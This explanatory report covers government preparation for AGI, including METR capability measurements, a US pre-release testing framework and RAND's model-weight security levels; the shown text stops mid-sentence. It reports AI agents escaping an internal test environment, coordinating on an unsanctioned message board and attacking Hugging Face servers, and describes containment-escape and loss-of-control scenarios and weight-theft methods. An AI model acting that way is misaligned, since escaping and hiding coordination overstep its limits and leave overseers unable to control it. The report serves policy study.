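# Government and national-security preparedness for artificial general intelligence

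## What governments would be preparing for, and how much time they have

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of mental tasks. To prepare for it, ministries, armed forces and intelligence services would need to learn what companies have built, protect it from theft, monitor foreign programmes, defend computer networks, put the technology to use, settle who holds which legal powers, and plan for emergencies. They would have to do this before such systems arrive or soon afterwards.

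Jim Mitre of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has long worked for the US military, testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gave no arrival date for AGI and acknowledged that experts dispute the pace of progress. He argued that AGI is plausible, and its consequences large enough, that security agencies should plan for it anyway. Nine months later Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI systems that "approach or achieve" AGI.

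### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ on how many kinds of tasks a system must do and how well it must do them. Mitre used the term for human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The legal publication Lawfare defines it in more economic terms, as AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thinking. Congress defined "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI in the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws.

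The gap matters because developers could satisfy one definition years before the other. Readers of the statute would disagree about whether it covers a system that outdoes experts at programming and mathematics but cannot manage a six-month project. Officials who wait for agreement on the label may prepare too late. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) took a more practical approach at a meeting with members of Congress and outside experts, discussing warning signs of more general and autonomous systems and "no-regrets" actions, which are worth taking whichever forecast turns out right. In practice, that means tying plans to particular abilities, such as breaking into a defended network, rather than to the term AGI.

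A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that builds them, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Producing them takes an enormous amount of computing, but they can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A capability jump is a rise in what AI can do that is faster or larger than institutions had planned for. This definition is deliberately relative, because the same model can be a jump for one agency and a routine upgrade for another that planned better.

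### Why the state depends on companies for knowledge

Governments directed the development of nuclear weapons and so knew, at least in outline, how far their own programmes had got, but private companies are building frontier AI. In the recorded version of the testimony, Mitre said one of the difficulties is that officials have to make a deliberate effort to understand the technology because government is not developing it. A developer knows how its unreleased models score, which of them its staff already use, and which research methods are working. A government learns these things when the company volunteers them, a law or contract compels disclosure, its spies or leaks reveal them, or the product goes on sale.

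Even invited outsiders get only partial information. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent part of 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with much deeper access than evaluators usually get. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions on risk, along with a table of what it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redacted material could help other AI developers move faster, a serious concern that a security agency worried about foreign developers would probably share. But the public, and any official without special access, must take the conclusions largely on trust.

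Ordinary testing before a release gives outsiders less information. METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.2 using API access (sending the model queries over the company's interface) and some information that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR's observations dated from 23 September, but outside readers did not see them until 9 November.

### RAND's five problems

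Mitre opened by asking the senators what the US government would do if a leading lab announced that its forthcoming model could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones. Part of the difficulty is that the government in this scenario learns about the model from the announcement. Mitre divided the rest of the difficulty into five problems.

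**Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's networks that a single cyber strike would leave the enemy unable to strike back in kind. RAND cautions that no clear technical route to such a weapon is yet visible. Another reason for doubt is that the strike would have to work on many unfamiliar systems at once, without a full rehearsal, and the attacker would have to be confident beforehand that it would. For now, the sensible task is to search for possible routes, as Mitre urged the government to do, and to watch whether anyone else has found one.

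**Shifts in national power.** The balance between states could also shift as their armed forces adopt AI at scale, even if no single weapon is decisive. Mitre gives the example of a contest between hiders and finders. If AI made it easier to pick out submarines or mobile missile launchers from sensor data, countries that rely on concealment would lose some of their protection. Mitre drew on the history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. This is hard to reconcile with the worry about wonder weapons. A lead of a few weeks could be worth almost any sacrifice if a decisive weapon is possible, but otherwise procurement and training matter more than who gets there first. The people who would have to choose between these priorities do not know whether such a weapon is possible. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for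 OpenAI, interviewed senior national-security leaders and found "deep technical uncertainty" to be a central theme, with AI's future unclear enough to support incompatible views of the security landscape.

**Empowered non-experts.** An AGI could act as what Mitre called a "malicious mentor", explaining the specific steps towards a weapon and fitting them to the user's situation. For example, it could help a person with little scientific training who wants to make a biological weapon and would otherwise get stuck. Mitre added that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one. But related technologies are also lowering the practical barriers, and AI agents may carry out some of the tasks themselves.

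**Artificial entities.** An AI system might gain enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right. Mitre describes a system with advanced programming skill that escapes its containment environment and operates across the internet, pursuing aims its designers did not intend. In the extreme case, called loss of control, an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. It is not obvious how deterrence, the usual tool against a hostile actor, would work against a program with no territory or population to threaten.

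**Instability.** The race to build AGI could itself cause a conflict. A government that believes, rightly or wrongly, that a rival is months from a decisive advantage might sabotage the rival's data centres or strike first. Mitre stressed that perceptions of what AGI can do could matter as much as the technology. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, examines whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If they do, governments could face this problem even if no one ever builds AGI.

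### How METR measures the speed of progress

All five problems get harder when officials have less time, so it helps to measure how fast AI is improving. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

The method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, starts with people. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises. A simple way to write the curve is

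P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, b sets how steeply success falls off, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, P is one half. So a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of one-hour tasks, on more of the shorter ones and on fewer of the longer ones. The figure does not tell anyone how long the model itself takes, which may be minutes, or how long it can safely run without supervision.

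Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which is more than three working days for a skilled person. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour on the earlier set of tasks.

### What that speed does to a government calendar

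If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) over t months. The table applies this formula to three intervals from US policy: the 30 days for which the June 2026 executive order lets the government see a model before release, a 120-day deadline of the kind presidents set for agencies, and the time between the defence law of 18 December 2025 and the 31 January 2027 deadline for a report it requires.

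| Interval | Days | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | 30 | 0.27 | 1.2 times |
| Agency deadline | 120 | 1.1 | 2.1 times |
| Defence law to required report | 409 | 3.7 | 13 times |

A model that goes through a 30-day review is still close to the frontier when it comes out. An agency with 120 days to write rules for AI on its own networks, for example, would see the horizon roughly double in that time. By the time the congressional report is read, models could have 13 times the horizon of those in use when the law passed, so any passage that only describes current systems will become outdated. A passage that sets out what the Pentagon should do once a model shows a given ability would stay useful longer.

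The growth factor of 13 holds up fairly well against measurement error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A 10 per cent change either way would put the growth factor between about 10 and 18. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual human testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. An error that multiplied every horizon equally would leave the growth factor unchanged, but one that grew with task length would alter it. ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error of the second kind, caused by METR recruiting stronger people for the harder tasks. The longest horizons are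 also less reliable because most of the human times for long tasks in METR's new set are estimates, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

### What the sum leaves out

First, METR's headline figures don't show how performance varies by type of task. They concern work with checkable answers, which developers can train models on by automatically rewarding correct results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found its evidence of acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, apparently for the same reason. Models have done less well on work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Faisal noted that Claude Opus 5.5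 reached "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas every model a year earlier had fallen clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of employees.

An attacker can usually tell whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked. METR's trend is therefore probably a better guide to AI progress in cyberattack than in intelligence analysis or military command, where nobody may know for years whether a judgment was sound.

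Critics also question how far the growth rate applies to everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the chart-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. An 80 per cent horizon is always shorter than a 50 per cent one, so these results are not directly comparable with METR's 27 hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart implies. If that is right, the factor of 13 is too high for messy office work, though it may still hold for coding. The comparison uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less, and its chart-based estimates are themselves extrapolated from a different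 index.

Even within software, multiplying task length by ten does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to regular. The finding therefore casts more doubt on interpretations of the early trend than on comparisons among today's models, whose time horizons are well past 30 minutes.

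Adoption also takes time. A ministry has to buy a model, clear it for sensitive networks and train people to use it, and a more capable model doesn't make these steps faster. A criminal group can skip most of them. The delay therefore affects defenders more than some attackers, which is a reason to start procurement and security approval early.

The trend could slow if current training methods stop producing gains or computing power runs short, and it could speed up as AI takes over more of AI research. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's assessment of the company as evidence that it had already crossed that threshold,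 and added that a naive extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, for example, growth over a 120-day deadline would rise from 2.1 times to about 4.6. The 3.6-month figure may already include some of the speed-up, so this is closer to a high-end scenario than a forecast.

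### Three tests of readiness

A government can show that it is ready for AGI by setting out what would happen if a company called tomorrow to say it had the million programmers Mitre describes. Forecasts are too far apart for it to rely on predicting when AGI will arrive.

The first test is whether it is clear who must act. A satisfactory answer names an office and a person who can make the decision, with a deputy for weekends. Naming "the relevant agencies" is not enough, because in an emergency each agency can reasonably assume that another is in charge.

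Government action also depends on the power behind it. An official may be able to ask a company to delay a release, hold it to a contract, or order it to comply under a statute, but only a statutory order binds a company that has signed nothing and wants to refuse. Power also includes practical means, since an order to inspect a model achieves little if the agency has no staff who can test it and no secure computers to test it on.

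The remaining test is how soon the action would take effect, counted from the first warning rather than from the day a committee reports. If the 110-day doubling time holds, models will have roughly ten times the horizon by the time a year-long response is complete, whereas they will have changed little after a week. An agency that needs at least a year to respond therefore has to make its main decisions before the warning.

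## Finding out what companies' models can do

A government can respond to a new AI ability within a week only if it learns of the ability quickly. For frontier models, learning of it takes five steps: the developer notifies the government, officials get secure access to the model, specialists test it, someone judges the results, and a warning goes to the people who must act on it.

### From notice to warning

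A developer gives notice by telling a designated government office what it has built, ideally including its own test scores and a planned release date. Officials can then query the model on the company's computers or run a copy of the weights on government computers. Querying is easier to arrange, but the company may see the questions, which could be secret. Running a copy keeps the questions private but creates a second place from which the weights could be stolen.

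Testers also need a version of the model without safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. When a model refuses, testers learn that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not what the model could do for someone who got round them.

How specialists test a model depends on the danger. For cyberattacks, they can give it a replica of a company network, the tools a hacker would use and many attempts. For biological weapons, they may have to compare novices who have the model's help with novices who don't, which takes much longer.

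Officials then have to interpret the results. If a model breaks into six of ten test networks, they must judge how it would do against real ones, which have active defenders but may run old software. They must then warn hospitals, banks and software makers, telling them which systems to fix and how soon, without showing attackers how to break in.

### The testing provisions of Executive Order 14409

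President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Much of it concerns network defence, but Section 3 gave three agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The three had to consult the president's science adviser, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

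The scheme begins with a classified benchmark that tests models for advanced cyber ability. The agencies use it to set a threshold, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses that threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The order contains no other definition of the term, so developers cannot tell from the text whether their own models qualify.

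Earlier federal rules relied on the amount of computing used to train a model, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *New AI Executive Order*. Developers could calculate that figure themselves. Measuring ability is a better guide to danger, because two models trained with the same amount of computing can have very different abilities. But developers then depend on the government for the result, which officials have to share only "as appropriate".

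The voluntary part comes next. Under the framework that the agencies had to design, a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

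The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered three would still be within the terms. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be some time before the public launch, so partners could have further weeks to find and fix weaknesses. An earlier plan allowed 90 days, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. At METR's measured rate of progress, the time horizon of the best models grows by a factor of about 1.8 in 90 days and 1.2 in 30. The shorter review therefore delays defenders and customers less, but gives testers a third of the time.

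The NSA can apply its benchmark and label a model whether or not the company takes part, according to Breaking Defense (2026), a military news site. But the agency would learn less about an uncooperative company's model, and might have to wait until the product goes on sale to test it at all.

### What has happened since August

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was ready by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials briefed invited companies the next day. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the participants include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed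 to the arrangement.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people at those briefings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it applies to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log who did. Various officials would take part instead of a single office, which makes it harder to tell who would have to act on an alarming result.

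Even the participants are largely relying on memory for the terms, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September. They had commented on a draft, but at the August briefing the White House did not let them scan or photograph the final version. The article's sources still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or how to tell which ones counted as new frontier models, a term whose definition one source summed up as "you know what I mean".

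Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who indicated that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked for the framework's release, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

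The government refused on 30 October, although it had agreed in September to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. For *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the small news site Bot Mutiny went through the government's index of withheld records, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government invoked several exemptions, including the one for national security, and argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage". The national-security exemption covers classified information, so the argument is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the matter.

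The index offers some evidence that part of the scheme is running. It lists 28 messages, nearly all emails, sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest was sent more than a month before the framework and a day before OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models a limited launch at the government's request. So officials were vetting early users while they were still writing the rules. The messages do not show whether anyone tested the models, or how well.

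They also suggest a weakness in the last step, the warning. The government withholds the names because they come from confidential customer lists. If those lists are the main source of candidates, a water utility that has never bought anything from a frontier developer has no obvious way to become a trusted partner.

Some of this secrecy is sensible. A developer that knew the benchmark's questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and the questions may reveal methods of attack. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that case for the benchmark in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. A bank needs to know whom to ask for access and who will call if a test goes badly, even if it does not need the test questions.

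### What the US and British testing bodies can see

Before the order, the United States already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. CAISI made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

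These agreements give CAISI a fairly good view of the models they cover. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records that the new agreements allow joint research and testing before and after public release, and that developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. But CAISI sees only what a company has agreed to show it, and developers without an agreement have no obligation to show it anything. The 2024 agreements also had no provision for telling the public about the tests.

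The order left CAISI's place uncertain. It names NIST only as a body to consult and gives the decision on covered models to the NSA. The NSA knows more than CAISI about offensive hacking and can work with secrets. CAISI is a civilian body that can publish, and its reports gave outsiders one of their few views of government testing. Administration officials then told it to pause those reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI can keep testing during the pause, but hospitals, state governments and other researchers can't learn from the results.

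Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also depends on companies' consent. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no British statute lets it demand an unreleased model. Companies have still given it substantial access. In 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested an Anthropic model before release. Its December 2026 results on attacks against simulated networks came from OpenAI models with their safeguards off, which requires the developer's help.

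The new American framework could make British access less secure. Nobody outside the process knows whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, and Britain did not respond to a request for comment for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with other governments. Even if it doesn't, a company that promises Washington the first look might leave British testers with only the days between the American review and the launch. Britain would then learn of a model's dangers at about the time attackers got access to it.

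### Models that never reach customers

A pre-release review is scheduled around a planned release date. A company that builds a model for its own researchers, or uses one internally for months before selling it, may not have such a date. The order lets developers consult the government about models "under development", but the access period runs up to the release to trusted partners. In August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios. Testing late is efficient because results on an early version may not hold for the finished product, but officials may first see a model long after the company's staff began using it.

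Models can be dangerous even when a company uses them only internally. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their test environment and gained access to servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety group, to investigate. Protect Democracy recounts that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and some 700 had joined the attack. A government review before release would not have prevented the attack, because the models were still being tested internally.

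OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, about six weeks after the incident. This counts in favour of voluntary disclosure, because the company explained why its safeguards had failed and the outside investigators published their own account the same day. But OpenAI chose the investigators and the timing. Axios found in September that the final text of the White House framework contains no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. EU law, however, requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

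Internal models also matter because they can speed up the next round of AI research, the effect METR studied at Anthropic. Testing a finished product would reveal little about this effect. Officials would have to know how many copies of a model a company runs, what work it gives them and what they can access on the company's network.

To see this, a government would need developers to notify it at a different point, such as when they first use a model internally or when it reaches a given score on their own tests. It would also need incident reports and continuing access, since a company may update an internal model every few weeks. After the recent escapes, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate and more visibility into internal deployments. Companies would have to show officials some of their most valuable secrets,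 and the government would need enough specialists to make sense of them.

### How testing fails

Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identified these gaps in the order in July:

- Major developers may decline to take part.
- The criteria for covered models may be too narrow.
- The review may be too short to find the risks.
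- The order does not define "covered frontier model".
- It relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had made no specific request for the vulnerability clearinghouse it has to set up.
- It leaves unclear who should do technical work such as building the benchmark, and with what resources.
- Sensitive model details and cyber-threat data, gathered in federal systems, could attract attackers.

The leaked rules on secure storage and access logs deal with the last of these, at least on paper, but most of the others remain unresolved.

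**The developer stays out.** A company may refuse to join because it distrusts the government or knows too little about the scheme. The news site Semafor reported that some in the industry worry that firms left out of the August briefings will not opt in because they know too little. Chinese developers have even less reason to join. A source for Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's good graces, which "China doesn't care about". Many leading Chinese models are open, and the framework excludes open models anyway. US agencies can download and test an open model without permission, but only after it has been released to everyone.

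The order's benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at guiding a novice towards a biological weapon could fall below the threshold. The leaked definition is broader because it mentions national-security risks, but it relies on "state of the art", which is a moving standard. A second-tier company's model in 2027 could be more dangerous than anything the government reviews today and still not count, because the leading models would have improved by then. A fixed ability threshold would cover that model.

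Thirty days may be enough to run automated cyber tests that the NSA has already built, but probably not to design a new test for an unexpected ability or to run a careful trial with human novices. If testers find on day 25 that a model can break a widely used program, the program's developers have five days to write a patch before the model goes to trusted partners, and users still have to install it. The AI company could agree to wait, but the order doesn't require it to.

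**People find better ways to use a model after its release.** A model's abilities depend partly on how people use it. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that asking an OpenAI model to think step by step raised its accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems from about 18 to 79 per cent, with no change to the model itself. Better tools, or many copies working together, can have similar effects. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and a benchmark that gives one agent one task could easily miss what such a group can do. A high score before release therefore shows that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the testers may have missed it. CAISI's agreements allow testing after release, which reduces this problem, but a developer cannot recall weights it has already published.

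### Should access stay voluntary?

Making access mandatory would directly address the first of these failures. A statute could require every developer above some threshold to notify the government and submit its models, with a penalty for refusing. Mandatory access would do less about the other failures, because a compulsory test can be as narrow or rushed as a voluntary one. The Congressional Research Service presented both options to Congress without recommending either, and noted that some bills would require evaluation before deployment.

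Those who want to keep the scheme voluntary can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models to CAISI since 2024 without a legal duty to do so. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the government can reach its goals this way. Its main worry is that officials with power over releases could block a model until the company makes political concessions, such as changing answers the officials dislike. The White House, in a statement reported by the law firm King & Spalding, warned that government oversight of models would chill free speech and innovation. Companies that cooperate willingly may also share early results and informal worries, whereas a company facing penalties may have its lawyers send only the minimum.

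All of this assumes that companies can refuse without being penalized. The order states that its testing section does not authorize mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly block any permit system without a statutory basis. Yet ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 and said it did not want such government access to become the long-term default, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July.

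*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that this sequence proves the scheme is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view in June. OpenAI said its decision was a response to a request, and nobody has shown that officials threatened it. But OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose access to its own market, so officials did not need to make an explicit threat.

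If these critics are right, the present scheme combines weaknesses of voluntary and mandatory systems. Companies feel pressure to comply, as they would under a mandatory system, but have no published standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. A developer willing to take the risk can still refuse to hand over its model. The fear of political interference is a good argument against letting officials block releases at will, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to notify the government that a model exists, since notice alone gives the government no veto. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The NSA is already responsible for building one, so Congress could attach a legal duty to it later,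 provided that it covers more than hacking.

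## Protecting model weights from theft

Testing a model before release helps a government decide who should get it first and which networks need fixing. But if a foreign intelligence service has already copied the weights, it gets the same abilities without vetting, and neither the company nor the government can take them back.

### Why weights are valuable and hard to guard

A frontier model's weights are the product of all the data, chips, money and research skill that went into training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that cost. To use the model, they would need only its architecture, which they might be able to infer from the weights, and enough chips to run it. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand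 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at the time, though prices have since changed.

Theft also ends the developer's control over who uses the model and how, because the developer can't monitor a thief or cut off their access as it can with a customer. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that a thief can also remove the model's safeguards.

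RAND has counted at least one leak of a leading AI model, and arguably two, involving models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak required the capabilities of a spy agency. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers and Mistral had given its model to early customers, so copies existed outside the companies' own networks.

Model weights are in use all the time, so a company can't just keep them encrypted on a disk in a vault, as it could with a file it seldom used. Chips must often reload a model's weights to produce each token, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the standards agency NIST (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). Many machines therefore hold usable copies whenever a service is running, and a gateway connects those machines to customers on the internet.

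Hardware in the largest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so developers regularly save the state of a training run in files called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and common security standards do not protect checkpoints well enough, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). The foundation also warns that monitoring tools that work on an office network may not cope with the volume of data that AI chips exchange during training. A thief moving files around inside the data centre may therefore be harder to spot than one sending them out.

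### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to get at model weights. Attackers have used the great majority of them in the real world. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going round that system, for example by finding a less secure copy
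- exploiting weaknesses specific to AI
- getting data out of isolated networks, or reading it from electrical and radio emissions
- gaining physical access
- tampering with suppliers' products
- recruiting, extorting or planting staff.

Some ways of stealing model weights cost very little. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND's list also includes far more expensive attacks, such as an armed break-in and a military takeover of the site. Strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another, because a company with excellent software security can still employ someone who takes bribes.

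The team then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and asked experts how feasible each method was for each class. Eight of the 38 methods looked infeasible for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal syndicates but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them.

RAND's five security levels match the five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

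| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
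| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing uses features built into a chip to protect data while the chip processes it, even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, although it was not ready for production use in 2024.

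SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how often the attacks they are meant to stop can occur. The top cyber powers can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, but they attempt only a handful of the highest-priority operations that SL5 covers. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers in its class, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. RAND thought that SL5 could not be achieved in 2024 and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

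These levels summarise expert opinion rather than measured break-in rates. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. RAND also gave reasons it may have underestimated the threat, including that the public never hears of many advanced attacks.

The scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and AI is changing that. Nevo, who led the RAND study, later wrote *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. It predicts that AI models will make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If this is right, criminals could soon use methods that the experts thought only states could manage, and a company that met the SL3 list in 2024 would need more measures to be equally safe today.

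### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project started in March 2025, is trying to turn RAND's top security level into a standard that companies can implement. It published its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The draft acknowledges contributions from senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, but states that this doesn't imply endorsement.

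The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use. A control is a single requirement, such as having two people approve a sensitive command. The draft is an overlay, which means it keeps NIST's wording and adds settings and guidance for AI. It covers 43 controls in 10 families, from access control to supply chains. Implementing all 43 would not be enough for a company to reach SL5, because the draft includes only the measures that take years to prepare. The task force plans to take most of the rest from existing rules for classified systems.

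The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, using access that their state has built up over decades.

The main defence is to separate the weights from everything else, in two stages. All development, training and internal use happen on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network are "weight enclaves", which contain only the machines that need direct access to the weights. Code may run there only after someone has tested and cryptographically signed it, so researchers cannot program interactively. Experiments that an AI model designs and runs itself take place on confined machines outside the enclave. Answers leave through a boundary where hardware limits the flow of data.

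Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and any data that exceeds the limit on outgoing traffic must travel on encrypted drives. This could rule out training one model across several distant data centres, because the sites would have to exchange updates constantly. The draft suggests swapping drives once a day for one type of training, but calls the idea speculative.

Companies can't put these protections in place at short notice:

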